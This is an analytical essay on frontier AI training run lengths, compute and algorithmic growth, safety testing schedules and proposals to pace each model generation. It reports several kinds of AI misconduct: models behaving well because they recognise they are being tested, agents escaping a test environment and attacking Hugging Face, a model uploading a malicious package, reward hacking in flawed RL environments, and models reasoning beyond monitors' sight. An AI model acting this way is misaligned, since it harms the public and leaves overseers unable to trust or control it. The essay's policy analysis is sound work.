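With fast growth, a three-month training run achieves 92% as much as the ideal one, so a company in a hurry loses little by stopping then. A year-long run achieves only a little over half as much as the ideal one.

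What to include in g depends on what a developer can change after a run has started. Using only the hardware trend of 2022, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a best run length of 3.6 years. Including growth in budgets reduced it to nine months. But if a company can add new chips to a run already in progress, a growing budget is no reason to delay the start, and the best length returns to 3.6 years. Algorithms are harder to change during a run. In a calculation added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that new chips could be added but that the original algorithms would be kept until the end, and got 10.2 months.

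Epoch AI has since updated the inputs to threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware, which gives a limit on run length of 8.6 months (90% confidence interval: 6.1 to 14.2). In its data on 38 frontier language models, runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, although the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the old rate. If they didn't, and growth fell from 4.5-fold to about 3.2-fold a year, the largest run would take two years to grow tenfold instead of a year and a half.

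The limit depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year for progress among companies catching up with the frontier. In the same formula, the lower rate would cut the best run length to about four months and the higher rate to less than three. But a commenter on MIRI's post objects that the range depends mainly on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, two models that needed an unusual amount of compute for their capabilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better data account for part of what people call algorithmic progress. A developer can often change the data during a run, which weakens the reason to wait before starting one and so favors longer runs.

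Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written in a 2023 mentorship programme that Epoch AI ran with Harvard students, found that researchers generally don't choose a run's length to get the most FLOP per dollar and seldom consider waiting for better hardware. It still called the upper limits plausible. Sevilla and colleagues had argued that companies needn't make the calculation, because those that choose run lengths badly will fall behind. The table suggests that this is true of very long runs, but that small errors in length would make little difference to a company's competitive position.

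The 1/g rule is a good argument against training runs of several years, but it doesn't show how often new base models will appear. A company with enough chips could start a five-month run every month, or finish a large run sooner by using more chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a company renting a small share of a cloud provider's chips should wait until close to its deadline and then train briefly on a large number of them.

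### Smaller steps towards a larger model

Competition is the main reason to split a large increase in compute into several smaller ones. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, a company whose newest model is nine months old is behind the trend by a factor of seven, and its customers can easily switch to a rival.

Intermediate training runs require fairly little extra compute. Suppose a company trains a series of models, each using ten times as much compute as the last. All the earlier runs together use 11% as much compute as the newest one. If the company adds a run halfway through every step, so that each model uses 3.2 times as much compute as the one before, the earlier runs add up to 46%. Reaching the same final size then takes 32% more compute in total, or about five and a half weeks of progress at 13.5-fold a year. Most companies would probably accept that to have twice as many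 new models to sell.

Developers already train several sizes at once. 机器之心 reports that four Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, entered post-training in the same batch. A company that makes a range of sizes does many of the intermediate runs anyway, without planning them as steps towards a bigger model.

A developer can also get several releases from one long run by copying the model partway through and finishing each copy with a shrinking learning rate while the main run continues. If finishing a copy takes a tenth of the compute used up to that point, releases at an eighth, a quarter and a half of the full run add about 9% to its compute. Training to those three points in separate runs would add 88%.

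The drawback is that the network's size stays fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests that training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on ten times as much text would bring roughly four-fifths of the fall in loss that a new, larger network would get from the same compute. Another tenfold increase would bring only about half the gain of a new network, and it would take 140 trillion tokens in total, which may be more good text than the developer has. Branching therefore works well for perhaps one tenfold increase, after which the developer needs a larger network.

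Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are continuing to pre-train existing models in this way. He reads the loss curves as suggesting that Fable 5.2 is probably Fable 5 with more training, and that Opus 5 may have been an early checkpoint of Opus 5.5. These are guesses from a few published losses, but they would explain how Anthropic could release several slightly better models in a few months without training each one from scratch.

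A developer can sometimes build the larger network out of the smaller one by duplicating layers or adding parameters in a way that barely changes the output at first, then continuing training. Suppose the enlarged network is equivalent to a new network of the same size that has been trained to the same loss. By the same formula, the developer would then save about half the compute of a run twice as large as the previous one, but only about 14% of the compute of a run ten times as large. Reusing weights therefore helps most when the steps between runs are already small. The enlarged network may also keep some of the old one's limitations, and a new design may be unable to use the old weights.

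Developers can stop reinforcement learning after any stage, so as it takes a larger share of compute, less of each model's training depends on finishing one long pre-training run. But reinforcement learning runs could eventually become long too. If an agent needs ten hours to complete a task, the training program can't score the attempt any sooner. Two hundred successive rounds of such tasks would take 83 days, however many chips the developer has. Developers can overlap the rounds or mix in shorter tasks, but the model then learns from attempts by slightly outdated copies of itself.

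A shortage of suitable hardware for serving a very large model can also delay its release after training. *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* discusses a model with six trillion parameters. At one byte each, these fill six terabytes of memory, about ten times what an eight-chip H100 server has. Splitting the model across many servers slows down every token because the chips have to exchange data over slower connections. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 Blackwell chips closely enough to hold such a model. Nesov expected xAI to have enough of these racks to serve all its users sooner than OpenAI, because xAI had fewer users. A company may therefore keep a large model to itself until it has the right machines, or use it to train smaller ones. Customers might then see several improvements at once.

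### Gains that appear only in large runs

Small steps work less well if some improvements show up only in big models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses two candidates, drawing on MIT FutureTech's experiments. One is the transformer, whose advantage over LSTMs (an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time) grows with model size. The other is Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between parameters and training text. The post suggests that researchers took two years to find this correction partly because it made little difference until runs became huge.

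The fitted loss formula supports that suggestion. Kaplan and colleagues' old recipe put too much of any increase in compute into parameters. If a developer starts from a well-balanced model and follows that recipe for a tenfold increase, the mistake wastes only about 8% of the compute, which is easy to miss among other differences between models. After a thousandfold increase, the recipe takes 2.2 times as much compute as the correct balance to reach the same loss. A developer that made only small comparisons would have had little reason to change the recipe.

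This gives companies a reason to keep some very large runs, because nobody can be certain that a method works at full size without trying it there. It is a weaker reason to make those runs rare, because the two recipes already differ slightly at small scale, and a careful team can measure the difference at several sizes and see it growing. Hoffmann and colleagues found the mistake mostly from models much smaller than the ones it affected most. Testing at small sizes fails when an improvement has no effect below some size, or when small runs are too noisy to reveal the trend.

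A large run can also bring several such gains at once. Effective-compute calculations would then underestimate the step, which makes large gaps between sizes more worrying.

### Retraining during an intelligence explosion

Retraining could matter even more if AI systems took over AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would find better algorithms for the next, and progress would accelerate without more chips. If every new generation needed a three-month training run from scratch, four generations a year might seem to be the limit.

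Davidson examined this objection in 2025 for the research group Forethought and concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use better algorithms to shorten runs as well as to improve models. If each round of research makes training ten times as efficient, a developer that has just finished a 90-day run could use the whole gain to make a better model in another 90 days. Or it could divide the gain equally on a logarithmic scale, so that the next model has 3.2 times the effective compute and takes 28 days to train. The following runs would take 9 days, then 3, and so on. Even an endless series of such runs would total only about 132 days, including the first 90 but not the research between runs, though each generation would be a smaller step than with full-length runs.

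The 1/g rule also suggests shorter runs, but with more modest reductions. At 100-fold progress a year, the best run lasts 2.6 months, and at 10,000-fold it lasts 1.3 months. A company could train for less time, but its model would be weaker than it might have been. Post-training and better scaffolds can provide some improvement between runs.

Several of the limits above would slow this process. Reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a minimum amount of time whatever the algorithm, and improvements that work only in large runs have to be tested in large runs. Better software doesn't make hardware failures rarer. The need to retrain therefore probably rules out an explosion within days if it starts from models that take months to train, but not one that takes less than a year. Shorter runs wouldn't give people more time to respond, either. In the example, the second, third and fourth runs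 together finish in 40 days and multiply effective compute more than 30-fold.

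## Testing and releasing a model that may be a step ahead

A developer can't be sure what a large training run will produce until the model exists, and by then the model can already do harm. Someone could steal its weights, or staff could use the model inside the company and lose control of it. The first safety policies therefore called for tests during training as well as before release.

### Testing at fixed multiples of compute

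In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but wasn't yet a serious danger. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would succeed at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too dangerous for the company's existing security.

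Anthropic saw that a run might overshoot a level, since "models are trained in discrete sizes". It therefore promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through a run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, so that a model that had only just triggered one would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering a test would be tested again at four times the effective compute, which is two-thirds of the dangerous amount, so the company would be warned in time.

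If a test triggered and the protections for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the risk. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down access to its parameters and consider deleting them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar schedules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

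### A 54-fold step under these rules

The developer in the earlier example released a model every 18.4 months, each with 54 times the effective compute of the last. Since 4 × 4 × 4 is 64, a 54-fold step contains nearly three fourfold intervals. A company that tests only the finished model skips two of Anthropic's checks:

| Rule | Checks due before the model is finished |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, every 2× | 2×, 4×, 8×, 16×, 32× |
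| Anthropic, every 4× | 4×, 16× |
| Google DeepMind, every 6× | 6×, 36× |

Skipping them could matter a great deal. If the previous model fell just short of triggering a test, the danger level is at six times that model's effective compute, and the finished model is at nine times the danger level.

Even a company that keeps to the schedule has little time to react. Suppose the run lasts 90 days at a constant speed and uses the improved algorithms from the start. It passes the previous model's total on day 2, the fourfold check on day 7 and, in the worst case, the danger level on day 10. The real margin is probably somewhat longer than those three days, since a large network early in its training is weaker than a smaller, finished one that used the same compute. But the tests may also take longer than three days, because Anthropic expected serious ones to require fine-tuning. So if the run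 is a very large step, a company with a sixfold buffer can't keep training during the tests and would have to stop the run at the check until it has the results.

The rule works much better with small steps. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and models are released quarterly, each model has only 1.9 times the effective compute of the last, so no fourfold check comes due between releases. Fourfold growth takes more than six months, so the three-month rule would usually require a test before the fourfold rule does.

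Another weakness is how companies measure effective compute. Anthropic suggested tracking it through the loss on a test set, but loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, the loss stayed the same while capability rose sharply, so only the time elapsed would have triggered new tests.

Laws that use raw compute have a similar gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, 机器之心 reports, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. That would cover many more of today's models, but any fixed threshold will need regular revision. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP run with 10²⁵ FLOP about two years later.

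### What checkpoints show before post-training

A checkpoint is a fairly good guide to what a model knows. GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams hardly changed after post-training, so a similar test of knowledge about pathogens, given to a late checkpoint, should come close to the finished model's score. Testing before safety training also has an advantage, because a finished model may score low by refusing to answer dangerous questions even when it has the knowledge. A thief with a copy of the model could remove those refusals by fine-tuning it.

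Testing checkpoints reveals much less about what a model can do over a long task. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions or use tools, so Anthropic promised in 2023 to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them. Its definition of AI Safety Level 3 included abilities that extra post-training could bring out for less than 1% of the total training cost.

The 1% limit on fine-tuning compute was much too low for later reasoning models. AI Futures Project estimates that post-training used about 20% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, so tests of a checkpoint fine-tuned within that limit could have missed much of what the finished model could do.

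The 30-step task used earlier shows how a test can miss a developing ability. If a checkpoint gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task on about one attempt in 800. A tester who makes 100 attempts will most likely see none succeed and may conclude that the ability is absent. If further training raises the rate to 97% per step, the finished model succeeds 40% of the time. Scoring the steps separately would have given a warning, but only if someone had already thought of the task and divided it into parts.

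Testers also want to know whether a model will deceive its users or ignore their limits, and reinforcement learning can change this after the last pre-training checkpoint. A finished model, though, may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. 机器之心 reports that, of the four Claude models that entered post-training together, Fable 5.2 had the best score for avoiding misaligned behaviour but also the highest score for awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

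### What replaced the fixed multiples

The sixfold buffer was hard to establish. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because no available method could predict the buffer's size with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. That is a reasonable defence of past practice, but it assumes there will be no sudden jumps in capability, which the buffer was meant to guard against.

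Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of many answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much. Yet Davidson and colleagues had estimated that chain of thought improved results on many tests as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would, and that choosing the best of 100 answers was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in mathematics. On tasks where those figures apply, leaving out one technique could use up the whole sixfold margin. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

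The bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the original version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says the company dropped that commitment because if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

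The company still promises to delay if it has a model capable of automating or dramatically accelerating AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second condition would be hard to meet now. On Anthropic's own index, its best released model is only 3 points ahead of OpenAI's, or about five weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

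Instead of testing models at fixed multiples, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising this to publish the analysis.

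This suits frequent releases, because the company doesn't have to produce a full report for every small update. But a series of small steps could add up without ever triggering the extra analysis. Five 1.9-fold increases multiply effective compute by about 25, and Anthropic may judge that none of the five models is significantly more capable than the one before. A brief discussion of risk in each model's system card (the technical document published at release) would then be enough to move the baseline every time. The regular Risk Reports limit how long this can go on, if they examine the accumulated gain.

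OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity also depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. Capability thresholds avoid the problems of measuring compute, but they require more judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

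Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in those judgements. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the models, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and the wording of its questions. The criticism was useful, but it came a month after Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview.

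Anthropic had earlier warned investors that it might imminently reach the threshold. In a filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it said that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model probably hadn't. The two statements are compatible because the filing also took future models into account. Acting on expected progress gives more warning than waiting for a finished model, but it may not bring in outside reviewers any sooner. The policy automatically requires outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Otherwise, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one.

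### The gap between internal and public models

Staff at a developer can follow a training run day by day. They see the loss fall, test checkpoints and often use the finished model in their own work before anyone else. An improvement that seems sudden to customers may therefore seem gradual to them.

Kaplan's figures of 4 December give an unusually clear view of the gap. 机器之心 lists AECI scores for three unreleased Claude models, the last of which is the strongest model Anthropic was using internally:

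| Unreleased model | AECI | Compared with Fable 5.2 (179.4) | First released Claude model to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 175.8 | −3.6 | Opus 5.5, in September (177.4) |
| September 2026 | 181.8 | +2.4 | none by early December |
| November 2026 | 186.3 | +6.9 | none by early December |

(These scores aren't on quite the same scale as those in METR's report, which gives Opus 5.5 a score of 174.5.)

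At a rate of progress of 29 points a year, the November model was almost three months ahead of any model customers could use. Customers got a model that matched the August one after about a month, but in early December they still had none that matched September's.

dprkay found much smaller gaps in METR's data. Two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. If each pair shares a base model, as dprkay assumes, those gaps show only what some extra training adds, while the November model also has a clearly lower pretraining loss than Fable 5.2. A gap of three weeks within a generation and three months between generations would be consistent.

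OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. Today's delays are shorter, but nearly as much progress happens during them. METR's time horizon doubled in seven months on the trend of that period, and at the current pace it gets more than four-fifths of the way to doubling in three months.

The gap matters because a model can do damage before its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) describes two serious incidents during testing: OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing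 site Hugging Face, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Gangwar also reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to show them. The August Risk Report covered Model 2, which 新智元 says Anthropic had finished training in July, so the public learned of that unreleased model fairly quickly. METR's appendix lists a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like employees'. They should see a step in capability much sooner than the public, but they may not be free to describe it. After its eleven weeks at the company, METR could publish its main conclusions, but it found some redactions difficult to describe without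 revealing sensitive information.

### Limited first releases

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an important model to selected users first. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing, which gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and early access was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, became generally available in June, so the head start lasted about two months.

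OpenAI took a similar step in mid-2026 at the request of the US government. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company showed officials the model and its plans, then gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. In tests on the software behind Chrome and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own, so it was below the Critical threshold. OpenAI still chose a phased release because tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and because it regarded Sol as a step change in capability.

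The company had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. This included an automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) that used more than 700,000 hours on chips equivalent to an A100. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, that is about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. OpenAI still wanted a preview with real users to learn whether the safeguards blocked too much legitimate work.

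OpenAI objected to making such government-arranged previews standard, arguing that they keep the best tools from customers and most defenders. This is a fair point about cybersecurity, where a hospital or small software project outside the chosen group has to wait. The objection is weaker if general access would help attackers before those defenders could install fixes. OpenAI planned to open access within weeks, which limits the wait but also the time for fixes.

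Anthropic has since made the division lasting. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The 2023 policy had already proposed something like this for cancer researchers who might need biological abilities too dangerous to offer everyone. The public can get most of a large gain in capability immediately while the most dangerous abilities stay restricted, if the safeguards on the public version work.

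### Frequent small releases

A company can also reduce the shock by releasing small improvements often. Users then have time to adapt, and a fault in one model can serve as a warning about the next. OpenAI, for example, used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 invent facts less often. Frequent releases also make dangerous abilities easier to anticipate, because outsiders can see success rates on long tasks rise in stages.

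However, each release takes time to test. If a thorough evaluation takes six weeks, a team that tests one model at a time can test about eight a year. A company that releases more has to hire more testers, shorten the tests or rely on results from earlier versions. Anthropic's decision to lengthen its testing interval suggests that even one round every three months was difficult in 2024. Relying on earlier results is reasonable when a new model differs little from its predecessor, but someone has to track how much the small differences add up to over several versions.

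Releases can also speed up the race between companies. Before GPT-4's launch, expert forecasters told OpenAI that waiting six more months would reduce the pressure to race. Amodei says of Anthropic's strategy that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, partly because good recruits prefer employers that have them, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A small release probably provokes rivals less than a large one, though a steady series of small ones may keep companies hurrying.

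Frequent releases seem better for safety than rare ones if the company trains at the same pace either way, because holding back models that already exist leaves the public and most outside researchers further behind. At Anthropic's recent rate of progress, a three-month delay adds about 7 AECI points to the jump at the next release. The argument is weaker for abilities such as designing biological weapons, where a single misuse could be catastrophic and society may have no chance to learn from it. For those abilities, restricted access and longer testing are worth the wider gap.

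Delaying a release gives testers more time with one model, but its successors may already be in training. Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run to January instead holds back the more powerful model that would follow the current Claude models. The current models stay on sale, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

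## Proposals to pace each generation

Most testing rules apply once a model is finished or nearly so. In autumn 2026, leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed what they call pacing, which means controlling how large the next step is or how soon another can follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguishes pacing from a halt because companies would keep training models. They would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

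### A limit on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November, he also proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He wants the industry to agree on a first limit and its milestone, then set further limits in the same way.

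机器之心 chose loss because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike benchmarks, doesn't reach a maximum score. He says it may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially risky.

The connection between loss and monitoring comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which linked lower loss to better unwritten reasoning. The paper also found that RL and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. A limit on loss would address only the unwritten reasoning. The paper describes its measures of both abilities as imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

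### One run under the limit

Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. OpenAI's best unreleased model is at 0.732, and the company is planning its successor. OpenAI would first use small models to forecast the full run's loss, as it did for GPT-4.

With the invented floor of 0.6 used earlier, the new model's avoidable loss can fall from 0.132 to 0.100 before it reaches the limit. If every tenfold increase in effective compute removes a third of the avoidable loss, reaching the limit takes about 4.8 times the effective compute of the last model. A tenfold increase would lower the total loss to about 0.688, past the limit of 0.70, so OpenAI would have to plan a smaller run or wait for the milestone. Forecasts can be wrong, so a careful company would leave a margin. Aiming for 0.71 instead of 0.70 would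 take about 40% less compute.

During the run, staff would compare the measured loss with the forecast. In well-tuned runs, loss curves have nearly the same shape at different sizes, so a deviation can show up long before the end. But lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces the loss further, so a checkpoint's loss may seem safely above the limit when the finished model's would be below it. A sensible rule would therefore use the loss a checkpoint would reach after this final stage, which staff can measure by running the stage on a copy.

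If the copy approached the limit sooner than expected, OpenAI would stop the main run and save it. The company could post-train and sell the finished copy, then resume the main run once monitoring had reached the milestone.

Applying one limit to several companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would solve this part of the problem. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 2,280 on a 12,000-character file. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 3,000 tokens and the other's into 4,000, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.57, but both models have a loss of 0.19 per character. The companies would also need to use the same test text and keep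 it out of their training data, perhaps by leaving it with an outside evaluator.

### A wait after training

Amodei's most clearly defined proposal concerns the time between steps. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

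His plan had three parts:

- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators continuing access like employees'.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

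In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that had just trained a frontier model would have to wait before using it to develop more powerful AI. This would leave time to evaluate the model before it influenced its successors.

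Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

How much a wait slows development depends heavily on its length. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build a new model with the help of the previous one. It could complete about four such cycles a year without a wait, 3.5 with a 14-day wait, and two with a 90-day wait. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Two weeks is a short time for a thorough evaluation, although testers can do some of the work on checkpoints.

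With a wait, a company could still train a model far beyond its last one, but it couldn't immediately use that model to take another large step. The wait is therefore most useful if the main danger is the use of models for AI research, and much less useful against a model that is already dangerous in other ways.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic's commercial position is a good reason not to rely on its 14-day promise. This concern applies less to a law enforced with the help of outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

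### Kaplan's objections to loss as the only limit

Pachocki's proposal was well received, with reservations. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, called loss a natural metric to track and set limits on. Mowshowitz considered it a good candidate for one measure among several, but thought that by itself it missed at least half of what matters. He wanted every frontier developer, including Google, to publish its losses. Even if the figures couldn't be compared between companies at first, they would show how each company's own models were changing. He also complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a concrete alternative.

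Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and a fuller answer. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The clearest problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Loss gives only a lower bound on capability, so a limit could catch very strong base models but couldn't show that the models it allowed were safe.

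A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. According to 机器之心, he says a developer could raise the measured loss without weakening the model that comes out of RL by changing how the learning rate shrinks at the end, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text drift away from the training data. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Lowering a capability score would mean selling a worse product or lying about the results, which auditors could more easily detect. Measuring a copy whose training has been properly finished would prevent the learning rate trick, but evaluators would struggle to prove that the other changes had no legitimate purpose.

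Kaplan's third objection is that a limit could push companies towards a more dangerous training method. If they couldn't improve their base models, they would do more RL on smaller, cheaper ones, and might move ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring is flawed, intensive training can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

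Kaplan also compares the four Claude models that entered post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit fell as the base model improved, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. The comparison doesn't test his main worry, which would require comparing a small base model given much more RL with a large one given less.

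Better base models could still make monitoring harder. Kaplan accepts that they may do more reasoning without writing it down, but he expects the models that monitor them to improve as well. This is plausible for monitors that check a model's actions, but less reassuring for those that check its written reasoning, because improving the monitor doesn't give it access to reasoning the model didn't write down.

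His objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too, so the two are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures:

- a score for general capability after post-training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people are still involved

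Both companies have promised to accept embedded evaluators, who would test the strongest internal models. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

The added measures would have caught o3, but mostly after OpenAI had trained it. Developers can forecast loss fairly well before a large run, but a model's ability to evade monitors is much harder to predict. A limit meant to prevent a jump in capability, rather than only delay the use of the resulting model, therefore still needs to use loss or another measure that can be forecast before training.

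### How a halt could enlarge the next step

Chips and algorithms can keep improving while training is on hold. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's own point that companies under a limit could use the time to find better training methods. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's early strategy, argues that a moratorium on large training runs would add directly to the compute overhang, and that companies could use the accumulated chips all at once when it ended.

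A limit on loss could stop progress in pre-training for a year if the monitoring milestone took that long to reach. However, neither Pachocki nor Amodei has proposed a year-long halt, and Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Suppose a company normally releases a model every three months, each with 1.9 times the effective compute of the last. If it stops training for a year while its chip supply grows 4.5-fold and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its next model can have 13.5 times the effective compute of the previous one. The company would then be back on its old trend, having taken one large step instead of four small ones. With the same invented floor as before, a loss of 0.70 before the halt would fall to about 0.66 in the new model, crossing the whole range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

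The result depends on how much really accumulates. In this table, algorithms that improve at half speed gain a factor of 1.7 in a year:

| Growth in compute during the halt | Gain in algorithms | Step after the halt | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | none |
| 4.5× | 1.7× | 7.8× | 2.5 months |
| none | 3× | 3× | 7 months |
| none | 1.7× | 1.7× | 9.5 months |

The top row is probably too pessimistic. Researchers can't fully test some methods without large runs, and a company with nothing new to sell may buy fewer chips. An overhang can also arise without a halt. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used so little of its compute that it could probably have trained a much larger one at any time. Still, even the second row shows a step four times the usual size.

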